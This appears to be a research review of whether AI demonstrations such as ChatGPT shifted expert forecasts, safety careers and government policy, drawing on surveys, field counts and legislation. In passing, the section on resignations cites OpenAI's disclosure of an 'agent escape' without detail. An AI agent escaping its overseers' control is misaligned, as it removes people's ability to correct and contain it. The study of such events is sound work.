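The longest series of expert surveys comes from AI Impacts. *When Will AI Exceed Human Performance?* (Grace, Salvatier and colleagues, 2017) reports the first survey, run in 2016. The researchers contacted everyone who had published at two leading machine-learning conferences in 2015 and asked when "high-level machine intelligence" would arrive. They defined this as unaided machines doing every task better and more cheaply than human workers. AI Impacts repeated most of the questions in 2022 and 2023. *Thousands of AI Authors on the Future of AI* (Grace, Stewart and colleagues, 2024) reports the 2023 results, from a sample widened to six conferences and journals. A separate team ran a similar survey in 2019.

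| Survey | Respondents | Response rate | Even chance of human-level AI by | Median chance of an "extremely bad" outcome |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| May–June 2016 | 352 | 21% | 2061 | 5% |
| Late 2019 | 524 | 20% | 2060 | 2% |
| Summer 2022 | 738 | 17% | 2060 | 5% |
| October 2023 | 2,778 | 15% | 2047 | 5% |

In the AI Impacts surveys, each person gave three years, each paired with a probability. The researchers fitted a curve to each person's answers and averaged the curves. The date in the table is the year when the average curve reaches 50%, so it doesn't show the very wide spread. The average curve from the 2023 survey also gave a 10% chance by 2027.

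The 2016 survey can't show how AlphaGo changed anyone's mind, because it began seven weeks after the match. By then it made no sense to ask when AI would beat the best Go players, so respondents forecast when it would do so under a harder condition, after training on only as many games as a top human plays. By the questionnaire's estimates, AlphaGo had played about a hundred million games against itself, and Lee Sedol had played about 50,000 in his life. The median forecast was 17.6 years, or roughly the end of 2033.

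*Future Progress in Artificial Intelligence* (Müller and Bostrom, 2016) reports an earlier survey of four groups of experts, conducted in 2012 and 2013. They gave an even chance that machines would be able to do most human professions as well as a typical person by around 2040 to 2050. The survey conducted in 2016 produced a later date, but it asked about a harder standard, which was doing every task better and more cheaply. The later date therefore doesn't show that AlphaGo made AI seem further away.

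The best evidence on individual experts comes from the 2019 survey described in *Forecasting AI Progress* (Zhang, Dreksler and colleagues, 2022). The researchers went back to the people who had answered in 2016 and matched 49 of them to their earlier answers. This group's forecast date for human-level AI moved from 2062 to 2076. With so few people, the change could easily be chance, but it gives no sign that three years of progress had made them expect it sooner.

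Forecasts for specific tasks did change. The 2019 respondents gave AI a 50% chance of writing a bestselling novel by 2034, at least 15 years earlier than the 2016 forecast. Zhang and colleagues suggested that recent advances in language models might explain the change. Researchers seem to have revised their forecasts for the abilities closest to what they had seen, but not their longer-term forecast.

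### The 13-year shift

That distant date hardly changed over the next few years, but then it moved from 2060 in the summer of 2022 to 2047 in October 2023.

The larger sample probably does not explain why the forecast date moved earlier. Grace and colleagues found that respondents from the two conferences they had also surveyed in 2022 had very similar opinions to everyone else. Researchers who took their first degree in Asia expected human-level AI 11 years earlier than others did, so a larger share of them would bring the date forward. But even a 20-percentage-point increase in their share would account for only about two years of the change.

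Forecasts for 32 specific tasks moved earlier by only one year on average, and 11 of the 32 moved later. A general speed-up in AI progress could produce both this small change and the 13-year shift for human-level AI. Human-level AI was about 37 years away in the 2022 forecast and 24 years away in the 2023 forecast, which is about 65% as long. At the same ratio, a task that was five years away in 2022 would be 3.25 years away in 2023, so its date would move only nine months earlier. A task that was two years away in 2022 would move slightly later. The researchers may therefore have revised their view of how fast AI was progressing without changing their minds much about what it would do next.

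ChatGPT and GPT-4 are the obvious explanations for such a revision, but the survey can't separate their effects from those of the other chatbots released that year, the open letter, or the extinction statement. Respondents answered seven months after GPT-4's release, so the shift was more than a few days' excitement.

### The extinction estimates that did not move

In 2022 and 2023, AI Impacts asked some respondents how likely future AI advances were to cause human extinction or "similarly permanent and severe disempowerment". The median answer was 5% both times. The mean went from 15.7% to 16.2%, and the margin of error on that change was about 3.8 points, so a rise of more than about four points is unlikely.

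On a broader question, researchers became less worried. Respondents assumed human-level AI would exist and divided 100% probability among five outcomes, from extremely good to extremely bad (for example, human extinction). The share who gave the worst outcome at least a 10% chance fell from 48% to 38%, and its mean probability fell from 14% to 9%. The ten-point fall is too large to be due to chance in samples of this size. Over roughly the same period, the share of Americans more concerned than excited about AI rose by 14 points.

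Timelines and risk estimates can come apart because they answer different questions. For any period,

P(extinction from AI) = P(advanced AI arrives) × P(extinction, if it arrives)

Expecting advanced AI sooner mainly raises the first factor, the chance that it arrives within the period in question. Over a long period, that chance may already be close to 100%. Suppose a researcher raises their estimate of the chance that advanced AI arrives this century from 90% to 95%. If they still put the chance of extinction given its arrival at 5%, their overall estimate of extinction risk rises only from 4.5% to 4.75%. The question about five outcomes removes the first factor, because respondents must assume that the AI exists.

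This does not fully explain the result, because an earlier arrival also leaves less time to make AI safe, which should raise the second factor. Something about the new systems may have reassured researchers enough to offset this. Kestin and Soares record one such argument from their Harvard event, that language models learn from human writing and so may understand human goals better. Many respondents may also have had no worked-out estimate and picked a small round number both times.

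Other answers barely changed either. In 2016, 2022 and 2023, the median respondent gave a 20% chance that technological progress would speed up dramatically within two years of human-level AI.

### Which account do the surveys support?

Some of the survey results look like Grace's gradual build-up. The share of respondents who wanted society to give AI safety research a higher priority rose from 48% in 2016 to 70% in 2023. Nearly all of that rise had happened by the summer of 2022, before ChatGPT, so most of it clearly did not depend on the most famous demonstration of the period. The share who thought that Russell's argument about misdirected AI pointed to an important problem, or to one of the most important in the field, rose from 39% to 54% between 2016 and 2023.

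Researchers continued to disagree, as Yudkowsky had predicted. In October 2023, seven months after the open letter called for a pause, 35% of researchers thought AI progress slower than the current speed would be better for humanity's future, and 38% preferred faster progress. More than half thought people's concerns about future AI risks came largely or almost entirely from misunderstandings of AI research.

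Yudkowsky's prediction that experts would stay about as uncertain as before fits less well, because a 13-year shift in their forecasts in one year is large. The extinction statement also showed that prominent researchers and company heads could say publicly that AI might end humanity without losing their standing. Someone who shared Yudkowsky's view could reply that a fire alarm is supposed to get people to agree on what to do, and the experts still did not agree.

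### A question's wording can matter more than an event

Question wording affects experts' answers more than ChatGPT seems to have. In 2023, some respondents were asked when machines could do every *task* better and more cheaply than people, and others were asked about every *occupation*. The date for occupations was 2116, 69 years later than the date for tasks, although the two achievements sound almost the same.

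Yudkowsky had seen a similar gap in the 2016 results and took it as a sign that respondents were saying what seemed socially acceptable rather than making estimates. The order of the questions could also explain the gap. People who received the question about all occupations were first asked when AI could replace truck drivers, surgeons, shop assistants and AI researchers. After giving a date for each, they may have felt that all occupations together must take much longer.

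The answer format also affects the forecasts. Half of the respondents named the years by which human-level AI would have a 10%, 50% and 90% chance of existing, and the other half gave the probability that it would exist by certain years. A 50% chance was 17 years away in the first format and 34 in the second. Both are shorter than the combined forecast of 37 years made in 2022, which is further evidence that the shift in 2023 was real.

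Estimates of extinction risk are at least as sensitive to how the question is asked. The researchers asked some people about extinction caused specifically by an inability to control advanced AI. The median answer was 10%, twice the median for extinction from AI advances of any kind, although the narrower event cannot be more likely than the broader one. Grace and colleagues also cite a study in which college graduates' estimates of the risk from AI differed by a factor of almost a million, depending on how the question was asked. Estimates were much lower when people first saw the odds of other rare events.

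The results also depend on who answers. The 2023 team described the survey only vaguely in its invitations, so that people with strong views about AI risk would not be more likely to respond, and paid people to take part. Still, 85% of those it reached did not answer. People who had thought more about AI risk tended to give higher estimates, so a survey that attracted them would exaggerate how worried the field is.

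### Where the figures stand now

The 2023 survey remains the standard reference for researchers' timelines. *Artificial General Intelligence Forecasting and Scenario Analysis* (2026), a review published in April, still gave the survey's date of 2047. The survey is now a poor guide to what those researchers think, because it predates three years of rapid progress.

The main newer source is a panel run by the Forecasting Research Institute, which studies how to improve predictions. According to *The Longitudinal Expert AI Panel* (2025), the panel began in June 2025 and had completed three surveys by November. Experts spent a median of 44 minutes on each survey and explained their reasoning in writing. The median expert expected AI to be about as important by 2040 as a "technology of the century". But experts disagreed about whether AI would by then solve one of the Millennium Prize problems,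 a set of famous open questions in mathematics. A quarter gave it at least an 81% chance, and another quarter gave it 30% or less.

The panel's best-known figure, 23%, is the experts' prediction of what share of the panel will say in 2030 that a scenario of rapid progress best matches reality. The institute first reported it as the chance that experts gave to that scenario, but corrected its wording after readers objected, as the discussion under *Introducing LEAP* (2025) records. An expert who was certain that progress would be moderate could still answer 23% if they expected their colleagues to disagree about it.

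People who work closely with AI risk give much more alarming estimates. In February 2026, the organisers of a gathering asked attendees about existential risk and how to spend resources on it. The 59 who agreed to make their answers public gave a median 25% chance of human extinction or permanent disempowerment before 2100, and a 50% chance that AI able to automate more than 90% of the roles in the 2025 economy would exist by 2033. This group is too different from the one that gave the 5% figure in 2023 for the two numbers to show how much expert concern has changed.

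### Do forecasts jump at a launch and then fall back?

Surveys a year or more apart would miss a forecast that jumped in the week of a launch and returned to its old level a month later. Forecasting platforms such as Metaculus, which combines its users' predictions, can record this because people can update their answers at any time. If forecasts regularly jumped and then reversed, that would mean forecasters were overreacting, since anyone could make better predictions by ignoring part of each jump.

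Another way to detect overreaction is to check whether forecasts made around a launch turn out too high. For example, OpenAI announced its o3 model on 20 December 2024, while people were filling in a survey for AI Digest's *AI 2025 Forecasts* (2025). The survey asked how well AI would do by the end of 2025 on several benchmarks, including RE-Bench, which compares AI systems with human experts on research engineering tasks. Forecasters expected AI to close most of the gap to the best human performance within the year. By May, OpenAI's o4-mini had already overtaken the median human expert, given a total of 32 hours.

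Epoch AI's *How well did forecasters predict 2025 AI progress?* later found that the median forecasts for AI research benchmarks were mostly accurate. AI did not fall well short of them, which suggests that the o3 announcement had not made forecasters far too excited. They therefore had little reason to reverse their views.

The o3 case is only weak evidence about timelines. Some respondents answered before the announcement and others after it, so the median mixes the two groups. A test score one year ahead is also easier to forecast than the arrival of human-level AI. The respondents expected fast progress in any case, and half thought human-level AI would arrive by 2030. Three-quarters gave at least a 10% chance that it would lead to something as bad as extinction.

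Forecasts about the Mathematical Olympiad suggest that forecasters have sometimes reacted too little to demonstrations. Kestin and Soares note that AI reached the winning standard more than a decade earlier than Metaculus users had expected in 2021. Forecasters who made that mistake would have good reason to move their dates earlier and keep them there. But people remember this question because the answer was so surprising, and forecasts whose dates were too early, such as those for self-driving cars, get less attention in discussions of AI risk.

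The Forecasting Research Institute's panel should eventually give better evidence because it surveys the same experts repeatedly. Its first three surveys covered different subjects (general progress, science, and the use of AI in society), so comparing them does not show whether anyone changed their mind. To show that, the panel would need to ask the experts the same question before and after a launch.

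### How ChatGPT changed the discussion on LessWrong

Experts can also change which dangers they discuss without changing their forecasts or risk estimates. LessWrong, an online forum that Yudkowsky founded, has been a centre of debate about AI risk for over a decade. Not all its users are experts, but many AI safety researchers post there, and over half of the respondents to a 2023 community survey worked in computing.

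Researchers analysed 884 LessWrong posts about AI risk and alignment (the problem of making AI pursue the goals people intend) from the year before and the year after ChatGPT's launch. They read a sample and found that some posts described an abstract risk, such as a future superintelligence that destroys humanity while pursuing an unrelated goal. Others described tangible risks from existing systems, such as criminals using a chatbot to write malware. They then wrote 32 example sentences for each kind of risk and used a program to measure which set each post resembled more.

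The share of posts about tangible risks rose from 28.5% to 39.5% after ChatGPT's launch. A similar comparison around GPT-4's release showed a smaller increase. Most authors wrote about both kinds of risk, so the change does not seem to come from a new group taking over the forum.

However, people on the forum kept writing about extinction after ChatGPT gave them something more concrete to write about. The reported test statistic implies roughly 280 posts in the year before the launch and 600 in the year after. If so, posts about abstract risk rose from about 200 to about 365, while posts about tangible risk tripled from about 80 to about 240.

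The classification is fairly rough. The program's labels matched the researchers' joint verdict on 85% of a test sample of 40 posts, and many posts mixed both kinds of risk. The year-to-year comparison also can't rule out a trend that began before ChatGPT. Above all, the study measured what people wrote about, not how likely they thought it was, so someone who starts writing about malware may be just as worried about superintelligence as before.

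### The mathematicians' declaration

AI has advanced much faster in mathematics than experts forecast. In 2016, machine-learning researchers expected AI to need about 43 years to routinely prove theorems worthy of the top journals. By 2023, their estimate had fallen to 22 years, and they expected AI to need 27 years to solve a long-standing problem such as a Millennium Prize problem. Less than three years later, leading mathematicians acknowledged that AI could already solve major problems in their field.

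Terence Tao and 24 other winners of the Fields Medal, the best-known prize in mathematics, signed a declaration of 11 September 2026 titled *A Severe Misalignment of AI in Mathematics*. They objected to AI companies treating famous problems as a benchmark, which they said harms mathematics. In their view, mathematicians really want understanding, and a solution is only a proxy for it.

Any worry the signatories had about AI's feats was about their own field. Writers and artists reacted similarly to the children's book made with ChatGPT in December 2022, although the medallists were defending the purpose of their work more than their income. The medallists' response also shows that experts can agree a feat is real and important without treating it as a warning about human survival.

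The declaration doesn't show whether the signatories think catastrophe is unlikely, because a public statement about mathematics would probably leave out extinction even if all of them feared it. It also doesn't show how many mathematicians agree with it, or whether they were less worried a year earlier. To find out, someone would have to ask mathematicians how worried they are about their field and about humanity, then ask again after the next major proof.

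## Do demonstrations change what researchers choose to work on?

A few leading researchers changed what they worked on after new language models surprised them, but it is much less clear that demonstrations have had this effect on large numbers of researchers. AI safety, the field devoted to reducing the risks of advanced AI, was growing quickly before ChatGPT, and the people in it mostly credit student groups, careers advice, conferences and books for their choice of work.

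The evidence consists of personal testimony, counts of people and papers, and surveys of people in the field. Testimony can show that a demonstration affected one person. Counts can show whether more people entered the field afterwards, but not why. Surveys record what people believe drew them in. None of these sources shows how many would have entered the field without the demonstration.

### Hinton and Bengio

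Geoffrey Hinton, whose research on neural networks underlies modern AI, announced in May 2023 that he was leaving Google and warned that AI could wipe out humanity. In an interview published as *The godfather of AI* (Lazarus, 2023), he named PaLM, a Google language model, rather than ChatGPT, and said it could explain why a joke was funny: "That shocked me." He had worried before about particular uses of AI, such as autonomous weapons and fake news, but had more or less ignored the threat to human existence.

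PaLM was only part of Hinton's reasoning. For 49 of his 50 years in the field, he had believed that brains were better than the systems imitating them. He now thought digital intelligence might be better, partly because thousands of copies of a model can immediately share what any of them learns. That argument doesn't depend on any particular feat. Hinton was also a Google insider, and by his account the company had had chatbots for a long time without releasing them, so he may have been shocked by something closer to a private trial than a public demonstration.

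Geoffrey Hinton called his reasons for leaving Google "complicated". He was 75 and found technical work harder. He also wanted to speak without censoring himself, and to praise Google's caution, which would sound more credible from outside the company. He might well have retired that year even if PaLM had handled jokes badly. Afterwards he began what the Centre for Media, Technology and Democracy's *Geoffrey Hinton vs. The End of the World* (2025) calls a campaign to convince governments, corporations and citizens. In U of T News' *Why Geoffrey Hinton is worried about the future of AI*, he urged young researchers to compare how many people improve AI with how many try to keep it under control, and to ask where they could make the most difference. He himself mostly moved from research to public warning rather than to a new research subject.

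Yoshua Bengio, who shared the 2018 Turing Award with Geoffrey Hinton, changed his research, and described how in an August 2023 essay, *Personal and Psychological Dimensions of AI Researchers Confronting AI Catastrophic Risks*. In 2019 he had read a draft of Stuart Russell's book about losing control of AI. He understood the argument but carried on as before because he thought human-level AI was decades to centuries away.

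When ChatGPT came out, Bengio looked for its failures and found some. Within a month or two he was more impressed than critical, because the chatbot had largely mastered language, which he hadn't expected. GPT-4 then showed clear progress in deliberate reasoning, which he had spent years trying to give neural networks. That progress probably came mainly from more computing power, training and data. He shortened his forecast for human-level AI to between 5 and 20 years, with 90% confidence.

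Bengio signed the open letter that called for a pause, read more about AI safety, and concluded that nobody yet knew how to make an AI agent controllable. According to TIME's *Yoshua Bengio*, he has since divided his time between raising awareness of the risks and studying how to curb them. In November 2023 he took on the first "State of the Science" report on the capabilities and risks of frontier AI, as *Podcast with Yoshua Bengio on Why AI Labs Are Playing Dice* notes.

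Bengio's essay is the best single piece of evidence that a demonstration can redirect a researcher, because in it he explains what had stopped him from worrying before. He had thought the danger was far off, and ChatGPT and GPT-4 undermined that belief. Russell's argument had not been enough to redirect him, but the systems might not have been enough without it, because a researcher who had never thought about losing control of AI could have seen GPT-4 only as an exciting subject to work on.

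### Why stories of conversion are weak evidence

Such stories get simpler as people retell them. Bengio wrote that his concern grew gradually over the winter and spring. An earlier TIME profile described his reaction to ChatGPT as "visceral", although it added that he took months to adjust. TIME's *Geoffrey Hinton* described Hinton as leaving Google "alarmed", without mentioning his age or his wish to praise the company. By the time he won the Nobel Prize, Fortune (2024) presented the joke as the impetus for his warnings. Memory probably simplifies events in the same way, and a sudden shock is easier to remember than six months of growing doubt. Bengio warned that cognitive biases were probably still affecting his thinking.

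A bigger problem is that journalists seek out the people who changed course. Yann LeCun, the third winner of the 2018 Turing Award, saw the same systems and continued to dismiss fears of extinction. Thousands of less famous researchers must have tried ChatGPT, found it impressive and returned to their projects without being interviewed about it. *How to become an AI safety researcher*, which draws on interviews with eleven people in the field, warns of this survivorship bias.

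Resignations are also hard to attribute to a single demonstration. The researcher who left Anthropic in September 2026 did so within two months of OpenAI's disclosure of the agent escape, but the reason Reuters gave was a general fear about the technology rather than any particular event. Resignations are also a poor measure of whether researchers change fields, since someone can leave a company and do similar work elsewhere, or stay despite being very worried, as Anthropic's Evan Hubinger did.

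### Did the field grow faster after ChatGPT?

The number of people working full time on reducing the risks of advanced AI grew from a few dozen in 2017 to over a thousand by 2025, according to *Building the field of AI safety*. *Estimating the Current and Future Number of AI Safety Researchers* (2022) estimated that about 300 people worked in technical research and 100 in other areas, such as policy, and its 2025 update raised those figures to about 600 and 500. Technical research grew by roughly 26% a year over that period, and the other areas by roughly 70%.

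The 2022 estimate came with a projection, made before ChatGPT, that implied 484 technical researchers in 2025. The update found about 25% more. ChatGPT could explain the difference, but so could a more thorough search, since the update included organisations that the original had left out.

The update's method makes a bend in the curve hard to see in any case. It gave each organisation its present number of staff for every year since its founding. If a company tripled its safety team in 2023, the curve shows the large team from the start. The founding dates are more informative, and counting them from the update's list gives this:

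| Year founded | Technical groups | Policy, governance and advocacy groups |
|---|---|---|
| 2020 | 3 | 2 |
| 2021 | 9 | 2 |
| 2022 | 14 | 4 |
| 2023 | 10 | 7 |
| 2024 | 15 | 11 |

ChatGPT was released on 30 November 2022, after the surge in new technical groups. More policy groups were founded in the two years after the launch (18) than in the two years before (six). ChatGPT may have persuaded people that governments would now listen. However, several of the new policy groups are government offices, such as the European AI Office, and their creation reflects governments' decisions more than researchers' choices.

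A loss of funding further complicates the comparison. The cryptocurrency exchange FTX, whose charitable fund had paid for AI safety work, collapsed in November 2022, the same month ChatGPT was released. That loss could explain the dip in new technical groups in 2023, and it might have made ChatGPT's effect harder to see.

Paper counts also grew steeply before the launch. A study cited in the discussion of the 2022 estimate found that preprints and forum posts on alignment rose from fewer than 20 a year in 2017 to more than 400 in 2022. Forum posts, which are much quicker to write, grew faster than preprints. The total grew by about 80% a year, and at that pace it would have reached about 2,400 in 2025 even without ChatGPT. Few fields grow that fast for eight years. But a rise from 400 to, say, 1,500 by 2025 would be a slowdown, even though it would look like a ChatGPT boom to anyone who started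 counting in 2022.

### The same events draw people into building AI

Researchers impressed by a demonstration may decide to build the next system instead of studying its dangers. After AlphaGo, South Korean scientists competed for grants to develop AI, and ChatGPT set off a much larger boom. OpenAI grew from about 300 employees in 2021 to about 3,000 in 2025. CSET, a research centre at Georgetown University, counted about 1.6 million American job postings for AI development between 2010 and early 2026. That figure counts postings rather than people, and most of the postings have nothing to do with frontier AI, but it is still far larger than the field studying AI's dangers, which has about a thousand people.

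Safety research can grow while its share of AI research shrinks. By one rough estimate, the number of machine-learning papers doubles every two years (about 41% growth a year). If so, AI research as a whole has grown faster than technical safety research has since 2022. Suppose that ChatGPT drew 200 people into safety and 20,000 into building AI products. The demonstration would then have brought researchers into safety while making the typical AI researcher less likely to work on it.

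The total also excludes people who work on safety outside safety organisations. University researchers often divide their time between safety and other topics, and a company's engineers may spend a month on safety tests before returning to other work. If demonstrations mainly cause partial or temporary shifts like these, the total would hardly change.

### Applications to MATS

Applications should respond to an event sooner than headcounts, because applying takes hours while finding a job can take years. MATS, the best-known training fellowship, pairs newcomers with experienced safety researchers. Its *How has the applicant pool changed across cohorts?* (2026) counts completed applications for five successive cohorts, beginning in 2024: 1,184, 878, 1,454, 1,296 and 2,210. The series starts too late to show what happened after ChatGPT's release.

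The record 2,210 applications for MATS's summer 2026 cohort cannot have been a response to Claude Mythos or the agent escape, because applications closed on 18 January, months before either event (MATS, 2026). MATS had also shortened the form so that most people could finish it in an hour or two, which would attract more applicants even if interest had stayed the same. About 26% of applicants had applied before, according to MATS's *Do returning applicants do better than first-timers?* (2026), so the number of applications overstates the number of newcomers.

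SERI MATS (2023), as the programme was then called, took applications for its summer 2023 cohort until 7 May, almost eight weeks after GPT-4's release. It had advertised more widely than before, including on a popular YouTube channel, but before the deadline the organisers wrote that they had yet to see a "massive influx" of applicants from these sources. Perhaps outsiders impressed by GPT-4 needed more than eight weeks to decide to apply for a research fellowship. The people MATS accepted were mostly insiders anyway. In a MATS survey that allowed several answers, half said they would otherwise have done independent research, 46% said independent study, and 41% mentioned a job at a tech company.

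Interest can also rise without changing the size of the field. In summer 2026, MATS made offers to 126 of 2,203 applicants, or 5.7% (MATS, *How many applicants made it to each stage?*, 2026). The number of people a programme this selective trains depends on its funding and how many mentors it can find, so a demonstration that doubled the number of willing researchers might add almost nobody to the field that year.

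### What people in the field say drew them in

In 2023, Coefficient Giving, the largest funder of AI safety work, surveyed 329 people who worked on global catastrophic risks or seemed likely to. An open-ended question asked for the four most important influences on their careers. Asya reports in *The case for AI safety capacity-building work* that 25% named a university group, 20% the careers organisation 80,000 Hours, 12% effective altruism conferences and 11% Eliezer Yudkowsky's writing. No AI system or event is on the published list, but the list includes only influences that at least five people named, so a few respondents may still have named one.

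This is decent evidence that most of these people did not have demonstrations in mind when they explained their careers. It's weaker evidence about ChatGPT, because someone alarmed by the chatbot in early 2023 would hardly have had time to change careers and enter the survey. The respondents therefore mostly describe how people joined before ChatGPT. The question also favours named groups over other influences. A student who tried ChatGPT, got worried and looked for a group to join might write only "university group".

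Coefficient Giving also had a stake in the survey's result. It ran the survey partly to evaluate its own grants, and 60% of respondents named something that Asya's team was funding. 80,000 Hours' *AI safety fieldbuilding* cites the same survey to argue that the field would have grown much less without organised recruitment, though it credits some of the growth to the "surge of interest" that language models produced. 80,000 Hours receives money from Coefficient Giving and came second in the survey. Its conclusion may still be right, but a survey by someone without a stake in the answer would be more convincing.

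Asya also collected eight individual career stories. Most begin with a book, a friend or a student group, and one person had decided in high school that human-level AI was coming. Only Adam's story mentions the progress of AI systems. He had assumed that superintelligence wouldn't arrive in his lifetime. At Harvard he joined an AI safety reading group, where he made most of his close friends, and he became more convinced that the problem was urgent as language models kept getting smarter. Both the group and the technology seem to have influenced him, the technology through a run of improvements rather than one event. Asya chose these people to show the value of recruitment programmes, so their stories aren't evidence of how common Adam's path is.

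### Data that would answer the question

The most useful data would be dated applications to several AI safety programmes, including rejected ones, in which people gave their reasons for applying. If the records began well before a demonstration, researchers could check whether more newcomers applied in the weeks after it and whether they mentioned it. Researchers would also need the same data for ordinary AI courses and jobs, to see whether applications to safety programmes rose more than applications in the rest of the field.

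The summer 2026 MATS application form asked applicants how long they had been engaged with AI safety, and *Do AI-safety engagement signals predict ranking?* (MATS, 2026) reports 1,235 usable answers. Subtracting those answers from the application date would show whether unusually many applicants started in early 2023. But many will have rounded to whole years, which is too coarse to separate the effect of ChatGPT from that of GPT-4. The data would also miss people who started in 2023 and soon found jobs or gave up.

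Using publication records would avoid relying on people's memories or sampling only those who had moved into safety research. Researchers could track the later work of everyone who published at the main machine-learning conferences in 2021 and 2022. The sample would include those who ignored ChatGPT, those who moved towards safety, and those who moved from safety to product development. The hard part would be deciding which papers count as safety research, especially since authors may add the word "safety" to work they would have done anyway, as some Korean applicants added "AI" after AlphaGo.

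## Do demonstrations change what governments do?

Demonstrations have probably affected when governments acted on AI and which dangers they acted on, but they have had less influence over what governments decided to do or whether the next government kept those policies. After ChatGPT's launch, legislators talked about AI far more but passed few laws quickly, and the main American response lasted less than 15 months. The most durable response was a change to a European law that officials were already negotiating when ChatGPT came out.

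### More talk than law

The US Congress heard from 18 witnesses at hearings on AI in 2022 and 131 in 2023, according to the *AI Index Report 2026* (2026), an annual survey by the Stanford University institute HAI. Congress clearly paid much more attention to AI in 2023, though the number of hearings may have risen less, since one hearing can have many witnesses. In 2025 it still heard from 102.

Stanford HAI's *Artificial Intelligence Index Report 2024* counted 405 mentions of AI in the British Parliament in 2023, compared with an average of 155 a year from 2016 to 2022. That average includes early years when few members discussed AI, so it exaggerates the jump. Across 80 countries, mentions rose from 1,247 in 2022 to 2,175 in 2023. They had been growing by about a third a year since 2016, and at that rate would have reached roughly 1,650 in 2023. The difference of about 500 is a crude estimate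 of the extra attention that came with ChatGPT, GPT-4 and the warnings that followed.

Attention rose again the next year, although Downs's cycle would suggest a fall. Stanford HAI's *Artificial Intelligence Index Report 2025* (2025), which used a different counting method, found a 21% increase in 2024. In *Meeting the Coming Wave*, Chueri and Törnberg (2026) searched 1.5 million speeches from 33 parliaments for terms related to AI and automation. The share of speeches containing them rose from 1.06% in 2023 to 1.70% in the first four months of 2026. Their data begin after ChatGPT's launch, so they can't show the initial jump.

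Stanford HAI's three reports also track action in the United States:

| | 2022 | 2023 | 2024 | 2025 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Witnesses at congressional hearings on AI | 18 | 131 | – | 102 |
| AI bills proposed in Congress | 88 | 181 | 221 | – |
| Federal regulations that mention AI | 16 | 25 | 59 | 58 |
| AI laws passed by the states | – | 49 | 131 | 150 |

(A dash means that the reports give no figure. A later recount put the bills of 2023 at 171.)

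Congress passed only four of the 221 AI bills proposed in 2024. Worldwide, Stanford HAI counted 30 new AI laws in 2023 and 40 in 2024, but 2022 remained the record year. In 2023, ChatGPT's first full year, legislatures discussed AI much more than in 2022 but passed fewer laws about it. National laws often take years, so work on the laws of 2022 must have begun well before ChatGPT. American states seem to have moved faster.

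Politicians can also pay attention to AI without being cautious about it. In the speeches connecting AI with work that Chueri and Törnberg examined, 55% of the proposed responses were about enabling or investing in AI, and 22% were about regulating or restricting it. Governing parties leaned further towards enabling AI than opposition parties did. Speeches about safety might show a different balance, but the pattern resembles South Korea's after AlphaGo, when most of the new money went to building AI.

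Some officials did become more cautious. *Local US officials' views on the impacts and governance of AI* (Hatz, Dreksler and colleagues, 2025) reports surveys of 524 elected officials of American counties, towns and townships in spring 2022 and 504 a year later. Support for government regulation of AI rose from 56% to 74%, and among Republicans from 43% to 68%. The share who expected AI's overall effect by 2100 to be negative rose from 35% to 55%. With samples of this size, chance would rarely produce a change of more than about six points, but Hatz and colleagues could not rule out other influences during that year. Most of the officials also thought they were unlikely to make any decisions about AI in the next few years, so their change of opinion may have had little effect on policy.

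### The EU AI Act: a gap that people had already noticed

The European Commission proposed the AI Act in April 2021. The proposal sorted AI systems by their use, so software that screened job applicants would face strict rules and a spam filter would not. This approach worked poorly for general-purpose models, because the same model can write a poem for one customer and screen job applicants for another.

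The Future of Life Institute and other critics raised this problem in a public consultation in August 2021, more than a year before ChatGPT's launch, as the institute recalled in an article for Tech Policy Press. The Council of the EU, which represents the member governments, adopted its negotiating position on 6 December 2022, six days after the launch. That text already had provisions on general-purpose AI, which officials can't have written in response to ChatGPT in so short a time. But the Council left most of the detail for the Commission to settle later.

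The European Parliament had not yet agreed its position. The Berkman Klein Center (2023) at Harvard University pointed out that this gave members a timely chance to add provisions. The position they adopted in June 2023 included specific duties for developers of large models. Parliament and the Council reached a provisional deal that December, and the final Act has rules for general-purpose models that are separate from its rules for particular uses. *Comparative Global AI Regulation* (2024) concludes that ChatGPT caught European policymakers off guard and led to significant adjustments.

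The drafts support that conclusion because they show the law before and after ChatGPT's release. Without ChatGPT, the Act would probably still have mentioned general-purpose AI, as the Council's text did, but its rules would probably have been weaker or come later. The Future of Life Institute judged that ChatGPT made the gap "politically impossible to ignore". The institute had campaigned to close that gap, so it has a reason to describe the outcome as inevitable, but the dates are consistent with its account.

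ChatGPT's effect on the EU AI Act depended heavily on when it was released. If OpenAI had released it in 2020, the European Commission might have included general-purpose models in its first draft. A 2024 release would have come after the negotiations ended, and changing the Act would have required a new proposal.

### Britain: a summit and an institute

Britain had much less legislation pending. In March 2023, two weeks after GPT-4's release, the government published a white paper that left AI to existing regulators. In April it promised £100 million for a taskforce on large AI models. In early June, about a week after the extinction statement, Prime Minister Rishi Sunak announced that Britain would host an international summit on AI safety.

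The summit took place at Bletchley Park on 1 and 2 November 2023. The United States, China and more than two dozen other governments signed a declaration that the most capable models could cause serious, even catastrophic, harm. Sunak also turned the taskforce into the AI Safety Institute, a government body that tests advanced models. None of these steps placed a binding limit on any developer.

The main evidence for an effect is that the government went from a white paper on encouraging innovation to a summit on catastrophic risk within about three months. GPT-4 and the public warnings are the most plausible reasons, but it is hard to say how much each contributed. The extinction statement probably did not prompt the summit, which was announced about a week later, because a government would normally need longer than that to prepare. Sunak may also have wanted a prominent role for Britain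 in a field that American companies dominated.

### The American order of October 2023

President Joe Biden signed an executive order on AI on 30 October 2023, two days before the Bletchley summit. It required developers of the most powerful models to report to the government, including on their safety tests. It also called for guidance on watermarking AI-generated content and for work on privacy, civil rights and jobs.

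Part of this agenda was older than ChatGPT. In October 2022 the White House had published a "Blueprint for an AI Bill of Rights", which dealt mainly with automated decisions that affect people's privacy and access to jobs, housing or credit. Congress had already told the government's standards institute to write a framework for managing AI risks. The duty to report on the most powerful models was newer and matched the worries of 2023 much better than those of 2022, which suggests that the events of spring 2023 changed what was in the order as well as when Biden signed it.

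Congress mostly held hearings. *Shared (Mis)Understandings and the Governance of AI* (2026) studies a series of Senate hearings called "Oversight of AI", which ran in 2023 and 2024 and included sessions on rules for AI, principles for regulation, and legislation. The hearings did not lead to a comprehensive law. Hatz and colleagues call Congress the biggest obstacle to such a law, because its members could not agree. An executive order does not need Congress's agreement, so Biden could issue one and the next president could cancel it.

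### What lasted

Donald Trump revoked Biden's order on 20 January 2025, his first day back in office. Three days later he issued a new one, on removing barriers to American leadership in AI. The reversal followed a change of president, not an AI event showing that Biden's rules were unnecessary.

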